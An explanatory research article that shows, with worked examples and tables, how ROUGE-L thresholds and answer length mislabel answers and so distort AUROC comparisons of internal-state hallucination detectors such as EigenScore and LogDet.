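# How answer length and faulty correctness labels distort the evaluation of internal-state hallucination detectors

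## How a hallucination detector is tested

Large language models sometimes write fluent text that is false or unsupported, which researchers call hallucination. A hallucination detector gives each answer a score, higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong, so that a user or a larger system can hold back doubtful answers. Some detectors check the answer against outside documents or ask a second model. Internal-state detectors use only what the model already computes as it processes the answer. They read its hidden states, which are long vectors that represent each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer of the network, and its attention maps, which are the weights that set how much each token draws on itself and on earlier tokens.

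Internal-state detectors are attractive because they need no database and often no training, and some need only one pass through the model. Two papers from 2024 set the pattern. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared the hidden states of several answers to the same question, while *LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, 2024) scored a single answer from its own hidden states and attention maps. New scores of this kind keep appearing. *D-Score* (2026), for example, computes one from a single pass and cites both papers as evidence that hidden states carry a usable signal. That evidence consists of test results, which depend on deciding which answers were wrong, a step that gets far less attention than the detectors do.

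### One question from start to finish

Chen and colleagues give examples of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, answering questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries with short reference answers. One question is where the body best absorbs iron. The reference answer is "in the duodenum", and the model answered "in the small intestine".

The detector uses Chen and colleagues' EigenScore, which measures how much a model's answers vary when it answers the same question repeatedly. Ten further samples gave several versions of "small intestine", "in the liver" twice, "fat" and "fatty tissues". Their EigenScore was −1.40, which indicates a good deal of disagreement, since identical samples score about −2.63. The detector flags the answer because this score is above the paper's cut-off of −1.74 for these cases.

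To find out whether the flag was right, the tester needs a correctness function, a rule that compares the answer with the reference. The usual one is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. Here that sequence is "in the", two words. Precision is the share of the answer that this covers (2/4), recall the share of the reference (2/3), and the F1 form is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

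F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in answer + words in reference) = 4/7 ≈ 0.57.

With a threshold of 0.5 the answer gets the label "correct", entirely on the strength of a preposition and an article. (The duodenum is part of the small intestine, so a lenient reader might pass the answer anyway. In their own marking of this case, Chen and colleagues count it as a hallucination.)

One answer gives no verdict on a detector. For that the tester repeats the procedure over thousands of questions and summarises the outcome as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name is unhelpful, but the quantity has a simple reading, which Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, write as

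AUROC = P(score of a correct answer < score of an incorrect answer),

with one answer of each kind drawn at random. A value of 0.5 is coin-flipping, 1 is a perfect ranking, and ties count half. Many papers multiply by 100.

Six of the printed cases are enough to do it by hand. The ROUGE-L column follows from the formula above.

| Question | Reference | Model's answer | EigenScore | Marking in the paper | ROUGE-L F1 |
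|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the body best absorbs iron | in the duodenum | in the small intestine | −1.40 | incorrect | 0.57 |
| Second book in the Alchemyst series | The Magician | the alchemyst: the secret of the immortal Nicholas flamel | −1.41 | incorrect | 0.18 |
| Who said "have you no sense of decency" | Joseph Nye Welch | Joseph Nye Welch | −1.85 | correct | 1.00 |
| From whom the United States won independence | the British Empire | britain | −2.23 | correct | 0 |
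| A good that can replace another good | A substitute good | substitute | −2.40 | correct | 0.50 |
| Who won the most Stanley Cups | Montreal Canadiens | the detroit red wings | −2.63 | incorrect | 0 |

Under the paper's marking, three incorrect and three correct answers make nine pairs. The iron answer and the Alchemyst answer each score higher than all three correct ones, so six pairs are in the right order. The Red Wings answer doesn't score higher than any correct one, because the model gave the same wrong team every time and EigenScore measures only disagreement between answers. The AUROC is therefore 6/9, or 0.67.

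The same six answers can also be labelled by ROUGE-L, counting those that score above 0.5 as correct. "Britain" then becomes incorrect because it shares no word with the reference, and "substitute" becomes incorrect because it scores exactly 0.5. The iron answer becomes correct. Two correct and four incorrect answers form eight pairs, and only one pair is in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.13. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 makes "substitute" correct again and raises the AUROC to 3/9, or 0.33. The answers and their EigenScores have not changed. Six selected cases are no evidence of how good EigenScore is, but they show how much the labelling rule can affect the result. AUROC still depends on the cut-off used to label the answers, even though it doesn't require choosing one for the detector.

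### The detectors that recur

LogDet, which Sriramanan and colleagues call the hidden score, is computed from a single answer. It takes the hidden states of all m tokens at one layer and forms their Gram matrix G, the m × m table of inner products between token vectors. The score is (1/m) log det G, the average logarithm of G's eigenvalues. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) interpret it as a log volume that grows as the token vectors spread out, with a larger score making the answer more suspect. In the original definition, the m tokens include the prompt as well as the answer.

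The attention score applies the same idea to attention maps. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the map is triangular, and the determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries. The score therefore reduces to the average log of each token's attention to itself, taken over tokens and attention heads. It also needs only one answer and takes very little compute.

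Effective rank measures how many directions the hidden states effectively use. It is calculated by dividing the eigenvalues by their sum, computing the entropy of the resulting proportions and taking the exponential. Four equally strong directions give 4, while one dominant direction gives a little over 1. Yeats and colleagues use the entropy itself, which they call matrix entropy. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) adapts effective rank as a hallucination score for single answers.

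Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, computed from a single answer. It uses the model's output probabilities and no hidden states, so it is not an internal-state detector, but nearly every paper includes it as a low-compute baseline.

EigenScore needs several answers, ten in the original tests. It represents each answer by a single vector, the hidden state of the last token at the middle layer. The score is the log-determinant of the covariance matrix of these vectors, divided by the number of answers. A constant, 0.001, keeps the determinant above zero. When all ten answers agree, nine of the ten eigenvalues fall to 0.001, which produces the −2.63.

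Semantic entropy also needs several samples. A second model groups answers that entail each other, so "britain" and "great britain" would normally count as one answer. The method then adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy over the groups. It doesn't use hidden states either, but it is the strongest well-known alternative to EigenScore.

Supervised probes are trained on answers already labeled correct or incorrect. A typical probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state of the final answer token. Santilli and colleagues trained one set of probes on labels from an LLM judge (a language model prompted to decide whether an answer agrees with the reference) and another on labels from ROUGE-L recall. Probes therefore depend on the correctness function in both training and testing.

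### Which rule makes the label

There is no standard rule. Santilli and colleagues collected the rules used in eight papers, *INSIDE* and seven others. Two of the seven are on semantic entropy: Kuhn and colleagues (2023) introduced it, and Farquhar and colleagues (2024) published a later version in *Nature*. Three more, by Duan and colleagues (2024), Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024) and Aichberger and colleagues (2025), each proposed another uncertainty method. The last two are on the LM-Polygraph benchmark, which Fadeeva and colleagues (2023) built and Vashurin and colleagues (2025) extended.

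| Correctness function | Used by | Threshold for "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1 | Kuhn; Fadeeva; Duan; Chen and colleagues | 0.5 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | Qiu and Miikkulainen; Aichberger | range from 0.1 to 1.0 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 (overlap of single words) | Aichberger | range from 0.1 to 1.0 |
| SQuAD F1 (word overlap, order ignored) | Farquhar | 0.3 |
| BERTScore F1 (similarity of token embeddings) | Fadeeva | none |
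| SentenceBERT (similarity of whole-answer embeddings) | Chen and colleagues | 0.9 |
| AlignScore (a model trained to check consistency) | Vashurin | 0.5 |
| LLM judge | Farquhar | none |

Santilli and colleagues point out that researchers first used the overlap measures on earlier question-answering systems, which were trained on the same dataset and had learned to answer in the style of the references. A general-purpose model prompted without examples has not learned that style, and answering in a full sentence is enough to lower its F1.

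The threshold also affects how far apart two detectors appear. Chen and colleagues varied it when comparing EigenScore with Lexical Similarity, a simpler detector that averages the ROUGE-L overlap between the sampled answers. They used LLaMA-7B on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. With the label threshold at 0.3, EigenScore led by 0.6 points of AUROC (76.4 against 75.8). At 0.7 it led by 4.2 (83.5 against 79.3). EigenScore won at every threshold, as Chen and colleagues point out, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the threshold, which is unrelated to either detector.

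### Two papers, two kinds of test

Chen and colleagues built EigenScore for question answering and tested it on 27,481 questions from four datasets. CoQA and SQuAD give the model a passage to read, while Natural Questions and TriviaQA require it to answer from memory. An answer counted as correct if its ROUGE-L F1 exceeded 0.5 or, in a separate set of results, if its SentenceBERT similarity to the reference exceeded 0.9. For LLaMA-7B under ROUGE-L labels, EigenScore scored higher than Lexical Similarity on CoQA (80.8 against 77.8), SQuAD (81.2 against 76.4) and Natural Questions (77.1 against 75.9), but lower on TriviaQA (82.9 against 84.0).

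EigenScore's figures were nearly the same with SentenceBERT labels, and somewhat higher on three of the four datasets with exact match, which requires the answer to equal the reference. The results are therefore robust to a quirk of any one labeling rule, but this doesn't rule out a fault the rules share. Exact match also penalizes a right answer with a few added words even more than the other rules do.

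Chen and colleagues controlled for length only within some of the methods they compared with EigenScore. Perplexity and length-normalised entropy both divide by the number of tokens, and the paper explains why they should. But none of the detectors uses answer length alone, so we can't tell from the tables how much of EigenScore's lead a word count would have matched. Scores were close on TriviaQA, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its answers being only one or two words long. Answers that short also vary least in length, which suggests that length may contribute to EigenScore's lead on other datasets.

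Sriramanan and colleagues, at the University of Maryland, wanted a detector that works on one fixed answer. Sampling is slow, they argued, and a model often repeats its mistakes. They also objected to the labels in *INSIDE*, on the ground that several hallucinated words can enter an answer without moving its ROUGE-L score much. (Later critics mostly complain of the opposite error, good answers that ROUGE-L marks as bad.) Their own tests drew mainly on datasets in which people had marked the errors:

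- FAVA-Annotation, 167 passages with hallucinations and 167 without
- the SelfCheckGPT set, 1,908 sentences from biographies written by GPT-3
- RAGTruth, in its summarisation part, where annotators marked each unsupported span

A fourth test used 500 passages from FAVA's training data, where a language model had inserted the errors on purpose.

The main result is the attention score's AUROC of 72.3 on FAVA-Annotation with Llama-2-7B, compared with 58.4 for LogDet and 59.0 for EigenScore. On RAGTruth, the two new scores were both weak, at 58.3 for attention and 57.2 for LogDet, averaged over answers from four other models. On the inserted errors, LogDet fell to 51.4, roughly chance, and a simple entropy over output probabilities beat both new scores at 77.0. For the SelfCheckGPT set, the paper instead reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which was 80.0 for attention and 72.8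 for the older SelfCheckGPT method. A random ranking would also score about 73, because 73% of those sentences contain a hallucination.

These figures somewhat overstate performance, because Sriramanan and colleagues report the best of 32 layers as measured on the test data, and the attention score varies considerably from layer to layer. However, they also show that layers 19 to 23 come close to the best result on FAVA-Annotation and that a few labelled pairs can identify this range, so the 72.3 is probably not just a product of picking the best layer. LogDet varies less across layers, but its detection performance is modest.

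*LLM-Check* does more than *INSIDE* to control for length. It divides both of its internal scores by the token count to remove their explicit dependence on input length, and its detailed worked example pairs a true and a false passage with equal numbers of tokens. However, it does not compare its scores with a length-only detector, and dividing by the token count may not remove every dependence on length. Human-annotated labels can also depend on length. A FAVA passage counts as hallucinated if it contains any error, and a longer passage has more places for one. If each sentence independently had a 10% chance of an error, a three-sentence passage would be labeled hallucinated 27% of the time and a ten-sentence passage 65% of the time. A detector that followed length would then score well above chance, even if every label were correct.

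Criticism of ROUGE labels therefore applies directly to the results in *INSIDE*, but not to the original results in *LLM-Check*, which don't use them. Other researchers introduced ROUGE labels when they tested LogDet on question answering. The main example is *The Illusion of Progress*, which compares LogDet with EigenScore, effective rank, semantic entropy and perplexity on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD, using answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. For each question, each model generates one answer with little randomness, which is labelled, and ten with more randomness for the detectors that need samples. The labelled answer gets one label from GPT-4o-mini as judge, which counts a refusal as a hallucination, and another from ROUGE-L F1 with a threshold of 0.3. The paper credits that threshold to Farquhar and colleagues, but the survey by Santilli and colleagues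 lists their 0.3 threshold under SQuAD F1, a different measure.

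## How word-overlap labels mark long correct answers as wrong

ROUGE-L came to hallucination research from summarisation. Lin, in *ROUGE*, introduced it in 2004 to compare automatic summaries with summaries that people had written. The shared word sequence behind the score is the longest common subsequence (LCS). For an answer of n words and a reference of g words, precision is LCS/n, recall is LCS/g, and

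F1 = 2 × LCS / (n + g).

Every extra word in the answer that doesn't match the reference lowers precision, and so lowers F1. It leaves recall alone.

Lin's formula has a weight that sets how much recall counts against precision, and F1 weights them equally. In the Document Understanding Conference, the series of summarisation contests that supplied Lin's test data, the weight was so large that only recall mattered. Summaries had target lengths, from about 10 to about 400 words, so a system had little room to raise its recall by writing more. Lin also checked the measure by correlating each system's mean ROUGE score with its mean score from human assessors. Testers of hallucination detectors usually depart from both practices by using F1, which has the answer's length in its denominator, and applying a cut-off to each answer rather than averaging scores.

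### How long a correct answer can be

Suppose an answer contains the whole reference in the right order, plus some other words. The LCS is then g, recall is 1, precision is g/n, and

F1 = 2g / (n + g).

With a threshold t, the answer counts as correct only if 2g/(n + g) is at least t. Rearranging for n gives

n ≤ g(2/t − 1).

The bracket equals about 5.7 at a threshold of 0.3 and exactly 3 at 0.5. An answer can therefore be at most 5.7 times as long as the reference under the lenient rule and three times as long under the strict one, whatever the extra words are. In whole words:

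| Words in the reference | Longest answer that passes at 0.3 | Longest answer that passes at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 11 | 6 |
| 3 | 17 | 9 |
| 5 | 28 | 15 |

These limits are for the best case, where the answer contains every word of the reference. If it leaves out one word of a three-word reference, such as a middle name, the limit drops from 17 words to 10 at a threshold of 0.3, and from 9 to 5 at 0.5. The limits are a little looser when a dataset lists several references for a question, because Lin's rule takes the best score over all of them.

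When the reference is short, it also matters whether a score exactly at the threshold counts as correct. Chen and colleagues required a score above 0.5, while Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, also accepted a score of exactly 0.5. With a one-word reference, the longest answer that can be labelled correct is two words under the first rule and three under the second.

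*The Illusion of Progress* reports that answers of more than 100 tokens always scored below 0.3, whether or not they were correct. This is expected from the formula, because 100 tokens of English is about 75 words, and a reference would need at least 14 words for an answer that long to pass. References in these datasets are mostly names, dates and short phrases.

### Verbose, reworded and nearly matching answers

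The error analysis in *The Illusion of Progress* gives one example for each of three types of labeling error. The scores follow from the formulas above.

| Question | Reference | Model's answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When *Pride and Prejudice* was written | 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | 0.08 | 1 | 0.15 |
| One element a topographic map shows | Relief | Elevation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
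| Number of episodes in season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy* | 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The Austen answer has twelve words and shares one with the reference, so its F1 is 2/13. It fails at either threshold only because it is long. Shorter answers with the same date would score higher. "It was written in 1813" would score 0.33 and pass at 0.3, and "Published in 1813" would score 0.5. According to the paper, this length penalty is ROUGE's most frequent error.

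"Elevation" scores zero because it is a different word from "relief", so any threshold above zero marks it wrong. The paper treats the two as equivalent here. A strict rater might object that relief means differences in elevation, but the problem also occurs elsewhere, as when "britain" scored zero against "the British Empire". This kind of error does not depend on the length of the answer.

Word overlap can also mark a wrong answer, such as "23 episodes", as correct. The number is wrong but "episodes" matches, so the answer scores 0.5. That passes a threshold of 0.3, and also a threshold of 0.5 if a score equal to the threshold counts as a pass. The correct sentence "There were 24 episodes in the fourteenth season" scores only 0.4, so it fails at 0.5 while the wrong answer passes.

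Lin's paper uses an example to show that ROUGE-L ranks a better sentence above a worse one. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the sentence "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5. But a tester who accepts every score of 0.5 or higher would label both sentences correct, although the second reverses who killed whom.

### How many labels are wrong

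*The Illusion of Progress* reports accuracy on the same answers under both ROUGE-L labels (threshold 0.3) and its judge's labels, which gives an idea of the scale of the problem. "Zero-shot" prompts contained only an instruction and the question, and "few-shot" prompts also contained five worked examples. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Dataset | Model | Prompt | Correct by ROUGE-L | Correct by judge | Share of ROUGE-incorrect answers that the judge accepts, at least |
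|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Mistral | zero-shot | 7.8% | 39.0% | 34% |
| Natural Questions | Mistral | few-shot | 20.9% | 35.8% | 19% |
| Natural Questions | Llama | zero-shot | 24.2% | 43.2% | 25% |
| Natural Questions | Llama | few-shot | 28.1% | 29.2% | 2% |
| SQuAD | Mistral | zero-shot | 5.8% | 25.3% | 21% |
| SQuAD | Mistral | few-shot | 16.0% | 22.6% | 8% |
| SQuAD | Llama | zero-shot | 20.2% | 25.0% | 6% |
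| SQuAD | Llama | few-shot | 22.0% | 18.3% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | Mistral | zero-shot | 29.0% | 64.8% | 50% |
| TriviaQA | Mistral | few-shot | 53.8% | 69.7% | 34% |
| TriviaQA | Llama | zero-shot | 58.8% | 71.1% | 30% |
| TriviaQA | Llama | few-shot | 63.7% | 69.4% | 16% |

In the top row, ROUGE-L marks 78 of every 1,000 answers correct, while the judge marks 390 correct. If those 390 include all 78, the other 312 are among the 922 answers that ROUGE-L marks wrong, or 34% of them. If the judge rejects some of the 78, that share rises, to at most 42% (390 of 922). So the judge marks correct at least a third of the answers that a tester using ROUGE-L would label as hallucinations. For Mistral's zero-shot answers on TriviaQA, the same calculation gives at least half.

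The judge also makes mistakes, though it agrees with human raters much more closely than ROUGE-L does. It would have to make a great many errors, nearly all in one direction, to account for the gap between 7.8% and 39.0%.

The paper also compares the labels answer by answer, which reveals errors that cancel out in the totals. Averaged over the three datasets, the ROUGE label has a precision of 0.629 and a recall of 0.971 for Mistral's zero-shot answers. (These are the ordinary precision and recall of a classifier, not the word-level quantities above, and they fit the accuracy table only if "incorrect" is the positive class.) The judge therefore accepts 37% of the answers that ROUGE-L marks incorrect, while ROUGE-L marks correct only 3% of the answers that the judge rejects. For Llama the two figures are 27% and 7%. Most of ROUGE-L's mistakes are thus good answers marked wrong, and if those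 answers are usually long, the mistakes will inflate the measured performance of a detector whose score rises with length.

### What worked examples change

The zero-shot prompt asks for an answer "as briefly as possible", but according to the paper, the models frequently ignored this. The few-shot prompt repeats the instruction and adds five questions with answers such as "Paris", "Seven" and "William Shakespeare". A model that copies this format writes answers about as long as the references, so n is close to g and the limit on length no longer matters.

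Mistral's results on Natural Questions fit that account. With five examples in the prompt, its accuracy rises from 7.8% to 20.9% when measured by ROUGE-L but falls from 39.0% to 35.8% when measured by the judge. A tester with only the ROUGE figures would conclude that the examples had nearly tripled the model's accuracy. According to the paper, some apparent improvements in the few-shot setting may come from better format matching.

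Llama's gap on the same dataset shrinks from 19 points to about one, but format explains only a small part of the change. Accuracy by ROUGE-L rises by just 4 points, while accuracy by the judge falls from 43.2% to 29.2%, probably because Llama refused more questions (692 of 3,610, up from 139). A refusal normally counts as wrong under both rules, so more refusals narrow the gap without making ROUGE-L better at recognising a correct answer.

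On SQuAD, Llama's few-shot accuracy is higher by ROUGE-L (22.0%) than by the judge (18.3%), so the judge must reject at least 17% of the answers that pass ROUGE-L. Short answers probably make this kind of error more common, since one accidental match counts for more in a two-word text than in a twenty-word one. Averaged over the datasets, the share of judge-rejected answers that pass ROUGE-L rises from 3% to 7% for Mistral when the prompt includes examples, and from 7% to 9% for Llama. Examples are still worth including, because they reduce the share of ROUGE-incorrect answers that the judge accepts to 26% for Mistral and 13% for Llama. Mistral's 26% is not negligible, however, and Santilli and colleagues likewise regard worked examples as only a partial remedy.

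### Why no single threshold works

An obvious response is to pick a better threshold. The trouble is that the right one depends on how wordy the model is. Suppose the reference is "Montreal Canadiens". A correct answer contains both words, while a wrong one might contain "Montreal" alone (the Montreal Maroons were also an ice hockey team). Their scores at different lengths are:

| Words in the answer | F1 with both words | F1 with one word |
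|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

At any length, the correct answer scores twice as high as the wrong one, so a threshold between the two scores separates them. That threshold must lie between 0.50 and 1.00 for two-word answers and between 0.09 and 0.18 for twenty-word answers, so no single threshold works for both. A threshold of 0.3, for example, accepts the wrong answer "Montreal Maroons" and rejects the correct twenty-word sentence that names the Canadiens.

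Santilli and colleagues found the same sensitivity in practice when they asked four models to answer in a single brief but complete sentence and tried ROUGE-L F1 thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The threshold that best matched human raters varied across datasets and depended heavily on how verbose the answers were. A badly chosen threshold can give almost every answer the same label. Mistral's zero-shot results on SQuAD come close to that, with 94% of answers labelled incorrect.

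Both customary thresholds, 0.3 and 0.5, remain in use. *SAFER* (2025), which presents a method for sampling and filtering a model's answers, uses 0.3 by default because many correct answers are worded differently from the reference. It cites Duan and colleagues for this choice, although the survey by Santilli and colleagues lists the threshold of Duan and colleagues as 0.5. The lower threshold helps reworded answers less than this argument suggests. An answer that shares no words with the reference scores zero, so "elevation" is marked wrong at either threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 mainly allows longer answers, up to 5.7 times the length of the reference instead of three times, but it also lets more wrong answers pass on a partial match. Besides ROUGE-L, *SAFER* labels answers with an entailment model and a small LLM judge.

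Wang and colleagues keep the threshold of 0.5 for answers from two Llama-2 chat models and Mistral-7B. Their new detector leads EigenScore by only 0.002 to 0.006 AUROC on average, so even a modest shift in the labels could change which detector scores higher. *The Illusion of Progress* notes that people have often thought ROUGE suitable for question answering because the answers are short and usually name a single entity. That is reasonable when the model's answers are short. If only the references are short, the problem gets worse, because the maximum permitted answer length is a multiple of the reference length g.

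### Recall as an alternative

Dropping precision removes the penalty for length. ROUGE-L recall divides the LCS by the length of the reference only, so the Austen sentence scores 1 instead of 0.15. Santilli and colleagues used recall with a threshold of 1, so an answer counts as correct only if it contains every word of the reference in the right order. This measure agreed with human raters more closely than the other overlap measures they tested.

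The strict threshold also rejects "23 episodes", whose recall is 0.5, though that answer could pass again at the threshold of 0.5 that the same paper used when it trained probes on ROUGE labels. "Elevation" still fails, as it would under any measure of shared words. Strict recall can also reject answers that are shorter than the reference. "Joseph Welch" would fail against "Joseph Nye Welch" because it lacks the middle name, although its F1 is 0.8.

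A more serious weakness of recall is that a model can pass by hedging. Asked who has won the most Stanley Cups, it might answer "the Detroit Red Wings, the Toronto Maple Leafs or the Montreal Canadiens". This contains the reference, so its recall is 1, even though the model has not committed to any team. F1 penalizes the extra words, rightly in this case, and would be 0.29, just under the lenient threshold. Santilli and colleagues mention that a model can exploit recall by producing several off-target answers alongside the right one.

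They also describe recall as independent of the answer's length. The length, n, doesn't appear in the formula, but the scores can still depend on it. Adding words to an answer can never lower its recall and will sometimes raise it, because a longer text has more chances to include the words of the reference. The summarisation contests limited this effect by setting target lengths, but a chatbot answering a trivia question usually has no such limit. Any effect of length on the recall label therefore favours long answers, the opposite of its effect on F1.

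## How well automatic labels agree with people

Two research groups have checked correctness functions for short-answer questions against human raters. One group studied 200 answers, chosen partly because their automatic labels disagreed, and the other studied 450 randomly chosen questions.

### Two hundred answers from Mistral

*The Illusion of Progress* reports the smaller study, which used Mistral's answers to Natural Questions. Three annotators marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and refusals then counted as incorrect. The annotators were unpaid friends and acquaintances of the researchers, all living in Poland. They agreed well with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.799).

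Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If they give the same label to a share p of the answers, and would do so on a share c if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions, then

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c).

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. (Kappa compares two raters, so the 0.799 is presumably an average over pairs of annotators.)

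The paper reports precision, recall and "agreement" for its GPT-4o-mini judge and for ROUGE-L F1 with a threshold of 0.3, counting hallucinations as the positive class. Only one set of whole-number counts for the 200 answers fits these figures. In that set, people marked 70 answers as hallucinations and 130 as correct, and the automatic labels divide as follows.

| Label source | Hallucinations flagged, of 70 | Correct answers flagged, of 130 | Precision | Recall | Agreement |
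|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 67 | 24 | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 67 | 100 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |

The judge gives the same label as the annotators on 173 answers, or 86.5%. Chance agreement would be 51.4%, so kappa is 0.723, which matches the "agreement" column. ROUGE-L matches the annotators on 97 answers, fewer than half, and the same formula gives a kappa of 0.142.

Both rules catch nearly all the hallucinations, so they differ only in how many good answers they flag. Like ROUGE-L, the judge wrongly flags more answers than it wrongly accepts (24 versus 3), but it makes far fewer errors overall.

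In discussing these results, the paper at one point describes ROUGE as having high precision and missing many hallucinations, but its table and abstract report low precision and high recall. A switch of the positive class may explain part of this contradiction. If "correct" is the positive class, ROUGE-L has a precision of 0.91, because people accept 30 of the 33 answers it marks as correct, and a recall of 0.23, because it marks only 30 of the 130 good answers as correct. But the switch doesn't explain the claim about missed hallucinations, because the answers ROUGE-L misses would then be correct ones.

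### Answers picked for disagreement

The paper's main text describes a random selection with "a balanced representation" of cases where ROUGE and the judge conflict, but the appendix describes a set that the researchers deliberately built from such conflicts. The recalls of ROUGE and the judge sum to 1.914, so the set can't have consisted only of conflicts. If it had, exactly one of the two would have flagged each hallucination, and their recalls would sum to 1.

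ROUGE-L flags 167 answers and the judge flags 91, so they must disagree on at least 76. They can disagree on at most 130, of which people accept 124 and reject 6. A sample in which they disagree on half of the answers would fit both the main text and the table.

The judge accepts 54.5% of these 200 answers, but only 39.0% of Mistral's zero-shot answers to the full dataset and 35.8% of its few-shot answers. The sample therefore has too many answers that the judge accepts, which are the ones ROUGE-L most often gets wrong, so 0.401 does not estimate ROUGE-L's precision in general use. The accuracies reported earlier imply a precision between 0.58 and 0.66 when ROUGE-L is measured against the judge on all the zero-shot answers. Precision might be somewhat lower against people, since the annotators accepted about a quarter of the answers that the judge flagged.

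The judge's 0.736 is not a population estimate either. It is probably too low, because the sample has many disputed answers and is therefore harder than usual. It is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.82 based on 91 flagged answers.

Looking only at answers where the two rules conflict gives a more robust result. In each conflict, exactly one rule matches the annotators. The judge matches them on 76 more answers than ROUGE-L, and that difference can come only from conflicts. The counts allow at most 130 conflicts, and in that case the annotators agreed with the judge in 103 of them, or 79%. With fewer conflicts, the share would be higher. Including extra conflicts in the sample doesn't distort this figure, provided that the researchers chose among the conflicts at random.

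### A random sample from Qwen

Santilli and colleagues avoided the selection problem by drawing 150 questions at random from each of TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA (a set of short factual questions). Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, answered each question in one brief but complete sentence. Four paid raters fluent in English labelled each answer.

The raters judged whether an answer conveyed the same meaning as the reference. Their instructions allowed extra detail, unless it introduced a contradiction, and told them not to use their own knowledge or look anything up. When an automatic label agrees with the raters, they therefore agree on whether the answer matches the reference. If the reference is wrong or out of date, both can be wrong about whether the answer is true.

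The correctness functions that agreed best with the raters were Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted as a judge, and AlignScore, a much smaller model built to check consistency. ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1 came next. Most of the other word-overlap and embedding measures agreed poorly with the raters, and a few showed no agreement because their thresholds were badly chosen.

Santilli and colleagues set BERTScore's threshold to 0.8 because that value gave the highest agreement with the same raters. This favored BERTScore in the comparison, but it still ranked below strict recall. For AlignScore they used the customary 0.5, and its agreement barely changed when they moved the threshold.

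They also plotted each correctness score against answer length. Unlike ROUGE-L F1, the judge and AlignScore showed no trend with length. This supports using either one, but the plots include only answers on which all the raters agreed, and every answer was meant to be a single sentence. The plots therefore don't show whether length affects a judge on disputed answers or whole paragraphs, where a tester might have more reason to worry.

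### Other measures of similarity

Measures built to compare meaning do no better than word overlap. BERTScore represents each token by an embedding, a vector that reflects its use in context, and matches it with the most similar token in the other text. "Elevation" can then get credit for resembling "relief". But the F1 form averages over all the tokens in the answer, so extra words that resemble nothing in the reference lower the score, as they do in ROUGE-L.

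*The Illusion of Progress* compares BERTScore with three other measures. BLEU, a machine translation metric, counts matching runs of words, usually up to four words long, so it is poorly suited to one-word references. SummaC uses an entailment model to find inconsistencies in summaries. UniEval is a trained evaluator with a version for factual consistency. The paper checks all of these measures against its judge's labels, not human labels. The figures below are AUROCs averaged over three datasets, where AUROC is the probability that an answer the judge accepts gets a higher correctness score than one it rejects.

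| Correctness function | Llama, zero-shot | Mistral, zero-shot | Llama, few-shot | Mistral, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.878 | 0.825 | 0.921 | 0.878 |
| UniEval | 0.830 | 0.706 | 0.933 | 0.801 |
| SummaC | 0.782 | 0.778 | 0.776 | 0.795 |
| BERTScore | 0.769 | 0.730 | 0.848 | 0.770 |
| BLEU | 0.624 | 0.682 | 0.536 | 0.627 |

ROUGE-L comes first in three of the four columns. This is compatible with its poor kappa in the human study, because AUROC uses the raw scores and needs no threshold. ROUGE-L can rank answers reasonably well and still produce bad labels when a tester applies a threshold of 0.3. A good ranking is not enough for testing the detector, which requires labels.

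The paper lists among its contributions a demonstration that n-gram and semantic metrics in general are badly misaligned with human judgments, but it provides that evidence only for ROUGE. It compares the other metrics with a judge that itself differed from people on 27 of 200 answers. BLEU disagrees with the judge so much that it is unlikely to be a good source of labels. Smaller differences, such as SummaC's lead over BERTScore, might not hold if the metrics were compared with human labels. AlignScore is not in this table, but Santilli and colleagues did compare it with human judgments.

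### Labels in dialogue

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested a similar range of measures on dialogue and question answering with a source text. The measure they call "GPT-4" agreed best with people on average, with a class-weighted F1 score of 0.74, where chance gives 0.50 to 0.56. The model was actually GPT-4o-mini, which is also the judge in *The Illusion of Progress*.

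Kulkarni and colleagues' results favour the judge less clearly if we separate the datasets by where their labels came from. Three datasets come from a benchmark called Begin, in which human annotators marked whether a dialogue response was faithful to its source. On these the judge averages 0.77 and Critic, a small classifier, averages 0.78, though Critic has an advantage here because it was trained on dialogue data. The judge's lead comes from two HaluEval datasets, where it scores 0.74 and 0.66 while Critic scores 0.49 and 0.53. Kulkarni and colleagues group all five datasets under human annotation, but HaluEval's labels record which answers ChatGPT deliberately wrote as hallucinations.

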